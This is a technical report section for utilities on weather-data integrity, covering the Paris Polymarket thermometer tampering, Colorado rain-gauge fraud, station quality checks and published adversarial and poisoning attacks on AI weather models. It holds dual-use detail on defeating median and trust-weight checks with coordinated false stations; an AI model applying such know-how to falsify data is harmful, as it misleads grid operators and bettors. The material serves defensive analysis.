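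The result reverses in the second row, where three vendors have taken the same wrong forecast from a shared origin and only one has the right temperature. The median excludes the correct forecast as an outlier and misses by 5.5 °C, while the mean misses by 4.25 °C. The median only works when fewer than half of the forecasts are wrong in the same direction, and a shared origin can easily make most of them wrong. In the third row, no method of averaging helps, and the vendors' close agreement would make the forecast look unusually certain.

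Performance-based weights reduce a vendor's influence only after it has done badly, so they give no protection on the first day of a fault. When an origin shared by most vendors fails, those vendors lose accuracy together, and moving weight from one to another helps very little.

There is still a good case for the median, because it protects against one bad vendor. If the four vendors' errors are unrelated and normally distributed, the median's standard error is about 9% larger than the mean's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference falls to about half a percent, because most of the error is common to all four vendors and affects the mean and median alike. A utility with similar vendors can therefore use the median with almost no loss of precision, though it won't protect against a mistake they all share.

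With the diagram, the utility can group its vendors by their main origin, take the median within each group, and compare the groups. In the second row of the table, the group with the shared origin gives 37 °C and the remaining vendor gives 31 °C. A gap of 6 °C should prompt someone to check the forecast before it reaches the load model. Averaging the two groups gives 34 °C, which happens to be better than the result of either method in the table. But averaging would give half the weight to a bad forecast if the lone vendor were the faulty one, as in the first row, so the comparison is better suited to flagging possible errors than to calculating a forecast.

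Someone then has to decide which group to trust. MISO's meteorologists already adjust a vendor's forecast when it looks inaccurate, according to PCI Energy Solutions, and PJM's dispatchers change load forecasts throughout their shifts. A meteorologist who sees 37 °C from one group and 31 °C from the other can check which forecast has better matched the morning's temperatures, preferably as measured by the utility's own thermometer.

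## Checking official and crowdsourced ground stations for tampering

Forecasts that disagree have to be checked against thermometer readings, which also help to correct later forecasts and train load models. A false reading can therefore do harm in several places. Faulty thermometers are an old problem. Deliberate tampering is probably much rarer, but in April 2026 the French weather service reported a suspected case to the police.

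### Two warm evenings at Charles de Gaulle airport

Météo-France, the national weather service, runs an automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris. Pilots and air traffic controllers use its readings. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, used this station alone to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris.

Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) gives the fullest account of the readings. On 15 April the recorded temperature reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9 °C, then rose to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes while humidity fell abruptly. The temperature had also jumped by about 4 °C on the evening of 6 April, and both spikes set the day's high. Bets on the two days totaled roughly $1.4 million, and each day drew more than twice the usual amount for Paris that month.

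One trader staked $119 on the temperature passing 18 °C on 15 April and made a $21,398 profit, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The bet was 20 times the trader's usual size, and the trader later deleted the account. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* describes a new account that won nearly $14,000 on a $735 stake for 6 April. The payouts alone prove little, because somebody wins whenever a long shot comes in. The weather data is better evidence, because an analysis cited by NPR found that no other station in the area recorded the spike. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, told DL News that weather does not produce such an isolated jump on its own.

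Reports differ on the details. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, put both peaks at 22 °C, while DL News gives 21 °C as the winning bet for 6 April. Mealha (2026), in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, assigns the 12-minute temperature rise to the first spike and dates the second to 19 April. Polymarket moved its Paris bets to the station at Le Bourget airport that day, which may explain the mix-up. Mealha also gives a profit of almost €30,000 for 6 April alone, about twice what the others report, so this figure may combine the two days. None of these accounts reports how long the temperature stayed high.

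The hairdryer in Mealha's title is speculation. Weather enthusiasts on a forum suggested a battery-powered one, and others suggested a lighter. Météo-France has said only that it based its complaint on "physical findings" about one instrument and an analysis of the sensor data. The fall in humidity is consistent with some kind of heating. Warming air from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C without adding moisture cuts its relative humidity by about 27%, for example from 60% to 44%. If somebody had changed only the temperature values in the data stream, the humidity readings would not have changed.

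Météo-France filed its complaint with the airport police for tampering with an "automated data processing system". French law uses this phrase for computer offences in general, so it doesn't imply that anyone broke in over a network. ANJ, the French gambling regulator, reports in *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) that the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to the national cybercrime police. ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket in July, and mentioned the weather bets among those that appeared rigged. The investigation was still open at the end of August, as Météo-France confirmed in Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026). The published accounts name no suspect. Polymarket let the bets stand, according to Mealha.

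Outsiders did much of the detection. Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, flagged both spikes to Météo-France, according to Kennedy and colleagues, and Hallali also reported the anomalies. A man quoted in Oddity Central's *Gamblers Allegedly Tamper with Weather Station Sensors to Win Polymarket Bets* said people attributed the first spike to sensor drift, then to a maintenance problem, and began investigating only after the second. A utility that relies on outsiders to report problems could have false readings in its data for nine days or longer before it hears of them.

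### Money that depends on a thermometer

None of these reports mentions a utility, and whoever caused the spikes probably had no interest in one. Somebody who wants to win a bet will choose a station because the bet depends on it, and any harm to a load forecast is a side effect. That makes the risk harder to judge, because a small utility's temperature data could be corrupted even if nobody would bother to attack the utility itself.

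Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on future events, expects its weather and climate trading to reach $1.1 billion a year at the current pace, up 500% from the year before, according to The Weather Company. The broker Webull, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the 2026 total through July at $564 million, already more than in all of 2025. The incentive to tamper with a single thermometer depends more on what one day's bet can pay, which in Paris was about $21,000 on a $119 stake.

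According to its help pages, Kalshi used to settle bets on daily highs and lows with the National Weather Service's final climate report, normally issued the next morning. On 14 August 2026, it began settling bets on New York's daily high with data from The Weather Company instead (Gil, 2026, *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*). The two companies announced a wider agreement on 27 August. Before supplying a reading for settlement, The Weather Company compares it with nearby stations and weather models and screens out physically implausible values.

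This should make tampering with one thermometer less profitable. Polymarket's response in Paris was weaker because it replaced one station with another. The Weather Company also says a settlement value may come from several observation sources. If a bet depends on several stations, though, a cheat has a reason to falsify several, possibly including privately owned ones. A utility that buys from The Weather Company should ask whether its own feed gets the same screening as Kalshi's.

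The rules of these bets name the sources that settle them, so a utility can check whether any of its own stations are among them. Those stations deserve closer monitoring, especially on days when the temperature is near a threshold that many people have bet on.

Insurance creates a similar motive because some policies pay out automatically when a measurement crosses a limit, without proof of a loss. Hallali noticed the Paris spikes because his company monitors that station for such policies. The vendor Xweather advertises secure weather stations to protect settlement data from tampering, but its sales page doesn't show how well they work.

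### Rain gauges in Colorado

Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, two farmers in south-eastern Colorado, were sentenced to federal prison for their part in a conspiracy to tamper with rain gauges, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado's *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*. Federal crop insurance paid farmers when less rain than usual fell, so the conspirators covered or damaged gauges between July 2016 and June 2017 to make the area look drier than it was. Some of the gauges belonged to NOAA and were part of the National Weather Service's operations.

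Both men pleaded guilty. Esch received two months in prison and Jagers six, and the court ordered them to pay a combined $3.1 million in restitution. They also agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle civil claims, without admitting liability beyond their guilty pleas. A whistleblower had filed a civil suit, numbered as a 2020 case, about three years after the tampering ended.

The Colorado case is better proven than the Paris one, and in some ways more worrying for anyone training models on old weather data. The Paris spikes were brief and obvious on a graph. A covered rain gauge records little or no rain, which is normal in a dry region, and the false record in Colorado built up over almost a year. Rain also varies a lot over short distances, so a rain gauge that disagrees with its neighbours is less suspicious than a thermometer that does. Most load models make little use of rainfall, but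 a utility that forecasts hydroelectric output or storm damage may depend on it.

### From a false reading to a utility's inputs

How much a spike matters depends on how the feed summarises the readings. If a thermometer reads 4 °C too high for 12 minutes within an hour and is right for the rest of the day, that hour's mean rises by 4 × 12/60 = 0.8 °C. Other common summaries change by very different amounts.

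| What the utility receives | Error from the spike |
| --- | --- |
| Mean of all readings in the hour | 0.8 °C |
| One reading per hour | 0 or 4 °C, depending on the minute |
| Mean of the whole day | 0.03 °C |
| Day's highest temperature | up to 4 °C |
| Midpoint between the day's highest and lowest | up to 2 °C |

The error in the daily maximum depends on when the spike happens. On 15 April the spike in Paris was 5 °C, but it raised the day's high by only 3.1 °C, from 18.8 °C to 21.9 °C, because the afternoon had been warmer than the evening.

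The table can also mislead because "daily average temperature" can mean either the mean of the whole day or the midpoint between the day's high and low. American weather records normally use the midpoint. A spike that hardly changes the mean could move the midpoint by 2 °C. Interactive Brokers, which offers trading in weather contracts, warns customers about a similar confusion. The National Weather Service publishes several data streams from each airport station, and they can disagree because the service processes the readings differently in each.

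Next, the utility combines station readings into a temperature for each zone. O'Hare has all the weight in one of PJM's zones, so if it read 4 °C too high for a whole hour, the zone's temperature would also be 4 °C too high. For a station with a weight of 30%, the same misreading would make the zone's temperature 1.2 °C too high. The 12-minute spike would cause an error in the zone's hourly mean of 0.8 °C at full weight and 0.24 °C at 30%.

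A false reading can also distort later forecasts. Suppose a vendor corrects its 7 p.m. forecast by the average error of the past 30 days. One reading that is 4 °C too high makes that evening's forecast look 4 °C too cool, so the vendor adds 4/30, or about 0.13 °C, to its 7 p.m. forecasts for the next 30 days. That error is small, but if the station read 4 °C too high for a fortnight, the correction would grow to almost 1.9 °C and make an otherwise accurate forecast too warm by that amount.

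The weather service may later correct a reading. The Weather Prediction Center's *National High and Low Temperature*, a daily list of American extremes, labels its values preliminary and notes that they may change before final quality control. Screening stored weather history therefore includes fetching the final values.

### Personal weather stations

A utility can catch a bad official station by comparing its readings with those from privately owned stations, of which there are many. Weather Underground, which belongs to The Weather Company, collects readings from stations of many makes, while Netatmo and Tempest collect them from the stations they sell. Claims Journal reports that The Weather Company's system takes in readings from more than 400,000 personal stations as well as official ones. Some owners send their readings to more than one network, so a utility that buys data from two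 networks may count the same thermometer twice.

An owner can add a station to Weather Underground by opening an account, entering the station's location and type, and getting an identifier to send with each reading. Nobody inspects the station in person. A weather service, by contrast, chooses the site of an official station and sends technicians to maintain it.

Most errors at personal stations come from where people put them. A thermometer on a south-facing wall partly measures the heat of the wall, and one left indoors mostly measures indoor temperature. Official thermometers sit in ventilated screens that keep the sun off, but Netatmo's outdoor unit is a small closed cylinder that gets too warm in direct sun. Some stations also have the wrong location on record because the owner never entered one or didn't update it after moving.

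Heating by the sun is the most difficult of these errors to handle because it affects many stations at once. On a clear afternoon, half the personal stations in a suburb might read 2 °C too warm. Averaging the stations wouldn't remove the error, just as averaging similar vendors wouldn't remove theirs. The error would also be largest on hot, sunny days, when a utility most needs accurate temperatures.

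Weather services have still found these stations useful. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute has used Netatmo readings since 2018 to correct its temperature forecasts for the next few hours, and found that this improved them. It first removes suspicious readings with automatic checks, including comparisons with neighbouring stations. This is good evidence that screening can cope with careless owners, but much weaker evidence that it can cope with dishonest ones, who could coordinate false readings across several stations.

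### Range and rate of change

Quality control usually starts with a range check, which rejects values that are impossible or nearly impossible for the place and season. It catches a thermometer that reports 80 °C, or a file that labels Fahrenheit values as Celsius on a warm day. It would not have caught the Paris spike, because the reading of 21.9 °C was warm for April but quite normal. The average April maximum at the airport, where the station is located, is 15.8 °C, and the April record is 28.6 °C, according to Météo-France's *Fiche climatologique* for Roissy.

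A second check measures the rate of change. The rise on 15 April averaged about 0.4 °C a minute. A steady rise at that rate would pass a check that rejected only jumps of more than 3 °C from one minute to the next, but a limit of 4 °C in any 15 minutes would catch it.

Tight limits can reject accurate readings because real weather can change quickly. A thunderstorm can cool the air by more than 5 °C in a few minutes, and if the check discards those readings, the utility loses good data in just the kind of weather that brings down lines. One compromise is to be stricter about sudden warming in the evening than about sudden cooling. Another is to flag the reading and use the next check to decide whether to keep it. MADIS, NOAA's system for collecting outside observations, similarly labels each value with the results of its checks, so users can decide what to accept.

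Range checks and checks for sudden changes are not much use against slow or steady tampering. A covered rain gauge that reports zero for weeks passes both, because zero is within range and the reading never changes. A check for readings that stay the same too long can catch a stuck thermometer, but it can't distinguish a covered rain gauge from a working one in a dry spell, since both report zero.

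### Comparing a station with its neighbours

Comparison with nearby stations exposed the Paris spike. Le Bourget, the station that Polymarket switched to, is about 9 km from the one at Charles de Gaulle. The *Fiche climatologique* for Le Bourget gives an average April maximum of 16.1 °C, 0.3 °C higher than at Charles de Gaulle. Le Bourget is 59 metres lower, which accounts for a difference of roughly this size, since air typically cools by about 0.65 °C per 100 metres of height. A 5 °C gap between the two stations for a quarter of an hour would therefore need an explanation, such as a storm that had reached only one of the airports.

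If two stations disagree, a utility can tell that one is probably wrong, but not which one. With more stations, it can compare a station's reading with the median of its neighbours' readings, after correcting them for height. In this invented example, the official station reads 21.9 °C, and the utility flags any reading more than 3 °C from the median of nine neighbours.

| False neighbours | Readings of the nine neighbours (°C) | Median | Gap | Result |
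| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.2, 16.4, 16.6, 16.8, 17.0, 17.1, 17.3, 17.5, 17.9 | 17.0 | 4.9 | Flagged |
| Four | 17.0, 17.1, 17.3, 17.5, 17.9, 22, 22, 22, 22 | 17.9 | 4.0 | Flagged |
| Five | 17.1, 17.3, 17.5, 17.9, 22, 22, 22, 22, 22 | 22 | 0.1 | Accepted |

With four false stations, the middle value still comes from a genuine one, so the median stays within the range of the genuine readings, however absurd the false ones are. With five, the false stations determine the median. The check then accepts the false official reading and would flag a correct official reading of 17 °C as 5 °C too cool.

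The mean fails with far fewer false stations. With four, it is already 19.4 °C, only 2.5 °C below the official reading, so the utility would have accepted the spike.

The limit of four includes stations that are wrong by accident. If two of the nine hang on sunny walls and read far too warm, three false stations are enough to control the median. The limit also depends on how the utility chooses neighbours. If it takes the nearest nine, an attacker can add false stations close by and push genuine ones off the list. If it takes every station within 10 km and nine of them are genuine, the attacker needs ten false stations for a majority. This makes a wide radius safer in a city with hundreds of personal stations. In the countryside there may be only three stations within 10 km, and a much wider radius brings in places with different weather.

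### Trust weights and many stations under one owner

In computer security, a Sybil attack is one in which a single party pretends to be many. Crowdsourced weather networks are vulnerable to it because registration is easy and they have little proof that the numbers they receive over the internet came from a thermometer. In Paris and Colorado, somebody apparently had to go to the instrument. Neither case shows that anyone has tried to falsify data from large numbers of personal stations, but a utility that relies on those stations as a check should plan for it.

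Trust weights are a partial answer. The utility gives more weight to neighbouring stations that have been reliable. It sorts the readings as before and takes the one at which the running total of the weights passes half of the total weight. In the last row of the table, suppose the four honest stations have been reporting for years and have a weight of 1 each, while the five false ones are new and have 0.2 each. The total weight is 5, and the running total passes 2.5 at the third reading, 17.5 °C. The official reading is now 4.4 °C away, so the utility flags it again.

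A common choice for a station's weight is 1/s², where s is the station's typical disagreement with a trusted reference. A station that is usually within 0.5 °C of the reference gets a weight of 4, and one that is usually within 2 °C gets 0.25. This makes sense for stations that nobody has tampered with, because their past errors are a fair guide to their future ones. But an attacker can let a station report accurately for a year and then falsify its readings on one evening. A fake station that copies the official reading would get an enormous weight, because its s would be close to zero. The utility should therefore cap the weight of any station.

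It should also limit the weight of any one owner, since five stations with one owner are one origin in the previous section's terms. An unscrupulous owner can open five accounts, but this may leave signs. The stations may have joined in the same week, share an internet address or exact coordinates, or report values that move together more closely than those of five real thermometers would. Shared coordinates can also be innocent, because some networks fill in a default location when the owner gives none. A utility that buys the data through a vendor usually can't see accounts or internet addresses, so it has to ask the vendor whether anyone checks them.

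A few stations under the utility's control are more useful for detecting tampering than many run by others. The utility could install thermometers at its substations, which are already fenced and monitored, using proper screens and keeping them away from transformers, which give off heat. Even three or four would give it a reference that nobody could override by registering new stations. The utility would still need to maintain and check them, since an employee or an intruder could tamper with them.

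Small, coordinated errors are the hardest to find. If five of nine neighbours and the official station all read 1 °C too warm, no single reading is 3 °C from the median, and they all pass every check so far. Comparing the official station with the utility's own thermometers over many days can reveal the error. Suppose the difference between them normally varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. A shift of 1 °C on one day is only mildly unusual. But if the daily differences are independent, their 30-day average should have a standard deviation of only 0.5/√30, or about 0.09 °C, so a steady shift of 1 °C is unmistakable.

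The best time to make this comparison is at night, because a daytime shift among the personal stations might only mean that the season has changed and the sun now reaches more of them. Sunlight would not explain an equally large shift at three in the morning.

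## Judging whether false observations can mislead weather models

Weather services share readings from their official stations, so a false temperature from one airport can reach forecasting centres around the world. It is unlikely to affect their forecasts much, because the centres have dealt with faulty instruments for decades. But in 2025, several research groups showed that tiny changes to the starting data of an AI weather model can make its forecasts badly wrong. Those changes were much more elaborate than warming a thermometer, and it isn't clear that anyone could make them in a working forecasting system.

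### Checks and weights at the forecasting centre

Forecasting centres screen observations before using them. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes rules that test whether a reading is consistent with earlier and nearby readings, and whether it is reasonably close to the background, the recent short-range forecast that data assimilation corrects.

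In the earlier invented example, an airport has a background of 29 °C and a true reading of 31 °C, each with a typical error of 1 °C. If the two errors are unrelated, the difference between background and reading should have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 °C. A centre that rejects readings more than four standard deviations from the background will accept those from 23.3 °C to 34.7 °C. It would therefore reject a false reading of 36 °C but accept one of 34 °C.

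Assimilation then decides how much the accepted reading counts. For one temperature, it looks for the value x that makes this cost as small as possible:

J(x) = (x − b)² / σ_b² + (y − x)² / σ_o²

Here b is the background, y is the observation, and σ_b and σ_o are their typical errors. The cost function rises as x moves away from b or y, and it rises faster for the one with the smaller typical error. Setting its derivative to zero gives the first section's formula for K, the observation's weight. Real systems replace the two variances with matrices that describe how errors at different places are related.

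When the background and observation have equal errors, the minimum lies halfway between them. The false 34 °C gives an analysis of 31.5 °C instead of 30 °C, so tampering that adds 3 °C to the observation raises the analysis by 1.5 °C.

Each additional observation adds a term to the cost function. If nine nearby thermometers with unaltered readings are equally accurate, the false reading contributes one of eleven equal terms, including the background term, and moves the analysis by only 3/11 °C, or about 0.3 °C.

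An isolated station has more influence, particularly if its readings stay wrong. Each analysis is the starting point for the next background, so a persistent false reading gradually moves the background towards it. If the forecast carried the whole error forward, a lone thermometer reading 3 °C too high would move the first analysis by 1.5 °C, the second by 2.25 °C and the third by 2.6 °C. As the gap between the reading and the background shrank, the check would become less likely to reject the reading. With nine accurate stations nearby, the error would level off at 0.3 °C under the same assumption. In practice, wind brings in air from elsewhere, and centres watch for stations whose readings differ from the background for weeks.

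Thermometers also supply only a small part of the data. About 100 satellites supply nearly 90% of what weather centres assimilate, according to Imgrund and colleagues. False readings from one thermometer probably do more harm through a vendor's local correction, where that thermometer may be the only reference, than through a global analysis.

### Extreme forecasts from very small changes

Imgrund and colleagues attacked GenCast, a Google model that forecasts in 12-hour steps from two recent states of the atmosphere. GenCast starts each step from random noise and refines it in stages, so repeated runs give different forecasts.

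The hypothetical attacker in the study wants to change the forecast for one place. The attacker has a complete copy of the model and can slightly alter its starting data across the whole globe. The study's example is someone who controls a weather satellite in polar orbit, possibly a hostile government, because such a satellite passes over every place about twice a day.

The changes had to average zero for each variable, and their standard deviation could be at most 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation. The reasoning was that one satellite in 100 accounts for about 1% of the observation error, so 0.25% should be a cautious limit. If the background temperature is typically off by 1 °C, the limit is 0.0025 °C.

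The experiment used ERA5 data for 2022 on a one-degree grid, with more than five million values in each atmospheric state. The researchers drew 100 locations from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, picked random dates, and altered the starting data two days before each target time. They counted a forecast as extreme if it was further from the seasonal normal than 99% of yearly maximum departures at a typical location.

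| Forecast for the target | Added noise needed for an extreme forecast | Average increase at the 0.25% limit | Share of attacks detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Wind speed, 12-hour average | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Rain over 12 hours | under 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

Places farther from the equator needed somewhat more noise, but still less than the limit. Two older attack methods mostly failed to produce extremes within that limit, so these numbers depend on how effective the attack is as well as how vulnerable the model is.

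Coordinated changes of thousandths of a degree can matter even though a real analysis contains errors hundreds of times larger, because random errors mostly cancel while coordinated changes add up. Suppose n starting values all matter equally to a forecast, and each changes by the same small amount. If the directions are random, the combined effect is typically √n times that of one change, but if every change pushes the forecast the same way, it is n times. With five million values, a coordinated pattern therefore has about 2,200 times the effect of random noise of the same size.

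The pattern therefore has to cover a very large area. The paper's abstract compares the attack to changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, which is easy to misread because the experiment limited the size of the changes but allowed them at every grid point. Whoever warmed the thermometer in Paris could make one large change in one place, which is a different kind of tampering.

The same method could hide real events. In one test, Imgrund and colleagues altered the data two and a half days before the peak of the 2006 European heatwave. The heat disappeared from the forecast for the target region and its surroundings, and forecast temperatures around the North Sea dropped to between 5 °C and 10 °C. A utility's meteorologist would surely question that forecast in a heatwave. A forecast that was only a few degrees too low would be harder to notice and could still matter to a grid operator.

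The low detection rates are less informative than they look. The test checked only whether the starting data contained more total noise than usual, and it assumed the defender knew the usual amount exactly. Variances add, so noise at the 0.25% limit raises the total variance by 0.0025², or about six parts per million. Even with five million independent values, chance alone moves the variance estimate by √(2/5,000,000), or about 630 parts per million. The test was therefore very unlikely to detect such small changes. The few detections probably came from targets that needed larger changes. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection isn't viable, but they also suggest looking for physical inconsistencies, since their attack did not have to obey physical relationships between variables. That seems more promising than measuring total noise.

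### FABLE and WAAPO

Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) had a more precise aim in *FABLE*. They tried to move the forecast for one place to a chosen value without changing forecasts elsewhere or making the altered input look unnatural. They also assumed full knowledge of the model. One of their two models, CLCRN, used daily weather at 1,320 North American locations. The other was a version of NVIDIA's FourCastNet that they retrained on ERA5 data for 2,048 points worldwide. Each model received only the variable it was predicting, so both were much simpler than GenCast.

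The temperature targets were 9 to 10 °C above or below the original forecast. On the ERA5 data, FABLE missed its targets by a total of 3.0 standard deviations, summed over the attacked places and times, compared with 37.6 for random noise. An older method called ALA got closer, at 0.6, but changed the input more than twice as much. FABLE's changes to the input averaged about 0.2 °C, far more than in the GenCast study, partly because the model takes in only about 25,000 values, which leaves a coordinated pattern fewer values to change.

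FABLE failed on rain, missing its North American rainfall targets by 69.4, slightly more than random noise did (69.0). But rain was the easiest variable to falsify in GenCast, so results for one model don't reliably predict results for another.

The FABLE experiments also include a solar variable, but it has no bearing on solar power because the ERA5 variable with this code measures sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere. That amount can be calculated from the date and location without a forecast. The variable's highest value, about 1,290 watts per square metre averaged over six hours, is also more than ever reaches the ground.

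Deng and colleagues also tried three standard anomaly detectors. The most sensitive one found 95% of FABLE's altered inputs, but only 65% of its alarms were correct. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered inputs, this detector also flagged about half of the clean ones, which is too many for a forecasting centre to use it as it stands.

Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called WAAPO in *Forecasting Fails* and tested it on FourCastNet with 20 weather variables and ERA5 data from 2018. They tried to make the 24-hour forecast resemble the 120-hour forecast. When they put no limits on the changes to the input data, the forecast ended up closer to the false target than to the real weather. Altering only the temperature near the ground changed the forecast in a similar way.

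Arif and colleagues then confined the changes to a patch around South America. The forecast there changed, but its temperatures did not match the target. The researchers suggest that the model dilutes a local change by mixing information between neighbouring areas. This is encouraging for defenders, although the evidence is mostly maps, apparently from a single starting date.

WAAPO's changes may also have been much larger than the paper implies. The paper puts the size of the temperature-only changes at 56.5% of that of random noise of 0.3 standard deviations in every variable, which FourCastNet tolerates well. But that noise is spread over 20 variables, while the changes are all in temperature. By the paper's formula, the typical temperature change is 0.565 × 0.3 × √20, or about 0.76 standard deviations. One standard deviation of global temperature is about 21 °C in the ERA5 data used for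 FABLE, so the starting temperature would be wrong by about 16 °C at a typical grid point. The same calculation gives about 12 °C inside the South American patch. If these figures are right, a simple comparison with the background would have caught both versions.

### From the experiments to a working forecast

All three studies alter the grid of values that assimilation produces, but a real attacker could alter only the observations that go into it. To plant the GenCast pattern, the attacker would need false measurements that pass the checks and then combine with the other observations to give the right tiny change at each grid point. Assimilation also spreads the effect of each observation over neighbouring points, which would tend to blur fine patterns. FABLE is designed to put more of its changes into fine detail, so blurring might weaken it more than most attacks.

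Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They argue that their noise limit is conservative and that assimilation might even help an attacker, because each analysis carries forward the effects of earlier observations. Both points are reasonable, but neither replaces a test that starts with false observations.

Timing is another obstacle. The attacker has to work out the changes before the centre finishes its analysis, using a prediction of that analysis. The centre also issues a new forecast every few hours, so the attack has to continue until somebody acts on the result. A utility can compare successive forecasts for the same afternoon, and a sudden jump of 10 °C is worth a phone call whatever the cause.

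The assumption that an attacker fully knows the model is the easiest to accept, because developers have published GenCast, GraphCast, FourCastNet and ECMWF's AIFS. An attacker without a copy would have to learn from the centre's own forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 trials on a model that runs every 12 hours would take 500 days. The attacker could instead build an imitation from past forecasts, but that would also take a long time. NOAA's fine-tuned version of GraphCast is an intermediate case, because the public version may or may not be similar enough to help an attacker.

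Some evidence from real operations suggests that changed starting data can cause errors in an AI weather model's forecasts. The "rain pox" fault in the AIFS, which ECMWF traced partly to new soil moisture values in its analyses, produced false rain. ECMWF made that change itself, and the change was systematic, so the fault shows that the model was sensitive to its starting data, but not that an outsider could have caused it.

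None of the three studies tests an attack on a physics-based model, so they can't show that AI models are more vulnerable than the systems they are joining. Physics models also turn small differences into large ones, which is why centres run ensembles. But attacks on a published AI model are easier to develop, because an attacker can run it on a single computer in minutes and try many changes, whereas a full global physics model usually needs a supercomputer.

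Comparing AI and physics forecasts seems worthwhile because false observations tuned to mislead one model may have much less effect on another. Imgrund and colleagues consider this inadequate, because a centre that consults the physics model only when the AI model predicts something extreme will miss an attack that hides an extreme event, and because a disagreement doesn't prove which model is wrong. Their objection is weaker for a utility that already receives both forecasts, since it can compare them every day and ask a meteorologist to look at a disagreement without first proving an attack.

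Imgrund and colleagues recommended delaying large-scale use of AI weather models unless the models' data sources could be fully trusted. When they presented the paper in October 2025, the AIFS had already been in regular service for eight months, and NOAA introduced its own AI systems that December. Utilities therefore have to decide how to use these forecasts safely, because waiting is no longer very practical.

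Some newer AI models skip conventional assimilation and read observations directly. Imgrund and colleagues point out that an attacker could then work out the effect of each false observation without having to get a pattern through a separate assimilation system. Such models may reject bad observations better or worse than a conventional centre does, depending on their training and on the checks applied beforehand. A utility should ask its vendor whether an AI forecast starts from a centre's analysis or from raw observations, and who screens those observations.

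Interference with satellite navigation is a more ordinary way for observations to go wrong. Many weather balloons and aircraft use satellite navigation to find their position, and the wind is calculated from how far a balloon drifts. Jamming blocks the signal, so the measurement usually goes missing, while spoofing supplies a false signal that may make the position or the wind wrong. A false drift of 600 metres in one minute would cause an error of 10 metres per second in the measured wind. The background check should reject many errors of that size, but the centre still loses the real measurement, as it did when NOAA's balloon sites stood idle. Because interference can affect a whole region at once, it could plausibly make forecasts worse, though steering a forecast to a chosen result would take far more control.

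An attacker could also leave the observations alone and change the forecast after the model has produced it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) altered GraphCast forecasts so that a program that detects tropical cyclones would plot a false storm track. For a utility, the equivalent is a forecast altered at a vendor or in transit. The attacker would not have to get false data through assimilation or know anything about the weather model.

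In September 2014, attackers compromised four NOAA websites, and satellite image feeds were temporarily disrupted, according to Arif and colleagues. They describe interrupted data, which users notice much sooner than false data.

### Poisoning a weather model's training data

The attacks so far are all input manipulation. Poisoning a weather model could affect every later forecast, even if all new observations were honest.

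Chichifoi, Merizzi and Colajanni (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning for Temperature Forecasting*, tested poisoning on a small scale. They simulated nine organisations that train one temperature model together without sharing their data. Each organisation trains its own copy, and a central server averages the copies and returns the result for another round. Each organisation had 2015 to 2020 data for one area from CERRA, a European reanalysis that uses ERA5 as a starting point. The model learned to predict temperature three hours ahead.

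In one attack, dishonest participants subtracted 2 °C from the correct answers before training on them. One such participant, active from the start, gave the shared model an average error of −1.9 °C, compared with −0.04 °C without an attack. This is surprisingly large, since one of nine participants with equal influence would shift the error by about 0.2 °C. Chichifoi and colleagues explain that a bias repeated in every round comes to dominate, but the eight honest participants also pull the model back in every round. The size of the effect also calls for caution because the abstract gives the largest shift from one participant as 1.7 °C, and the results list identical error scores for two different attacks.

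The other attack set one corner of a participant's area to the highest temperature in the data. With one or three dishonest participants, the mean squared error rose from 4.1 to at most 4.8. With five dishonest participants out of nine, the error reached 22.2 when the attack began at the start of training.

Chichifoi and colleagues also tried a defence that discards the most extreme values before averaging the copies. It worked well against the 2 °C attack, keeping the squared error below 4.7, but against three participants with a false hot corner it raised the error from 4.7 to 33.4. They attribute this to weather differing so much between regions that the defence discarded honest contributions and kept false ones. A group of utilities planning to train a shared model should therefore test any such defence on its own data before relying on it.

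The dishonest participants in this experiment falsified only their own training answers and left the reanalysis intact. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a weather model were trained on a version of ERA5 that had assimilated false observations. Assimilation would reduce the effect of most false readings, and a long training period would dilute what remained, since one false year is only a fortieth of a 40-year training set.

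Fine-tuning gives recent errors more influence on a model. NOAA fine-tuned AIGFS on four years of its own analyses, so one bad year would make up a quarter of the fine-tuning data. ECMWF adapted the AIFS to its latest upgrade with five months of prototype data, and a fault lasting that long could affect all of it. These fractions don't measure the damage, because fine-tuning doesn't erase everything the model learned before, but they suggest that developers should check the recent data most carefully.

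### How a false forecast enters a utility's history

If someone managed to plant the GenCast pattern, errors of thousandths of a degree in the starting data could make the forecast wrong by 20 °C. Only a utility that trains on archived forecasts would then have much training data to clean.

One bad forecast run can fill many rows in a utility's archive. A utility that saves hourly temperatures for seven days ahead stores 168 values per location from each run, while one that saves only the next day's values from one morning run stores 24. The attacker may care about only one afternoon, so not all of these values need to be wrong, but the false weather has to develop within the forecast and may also affect the surrounding hours.

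The false forecast can also affect utilities that didn't use it at the time. A vendor that archives its forecasts may sell them years later as training data, and a new customer won't remember that this one was wrong. The vendor may also use the archive to calculate corrections for its future forecasts.

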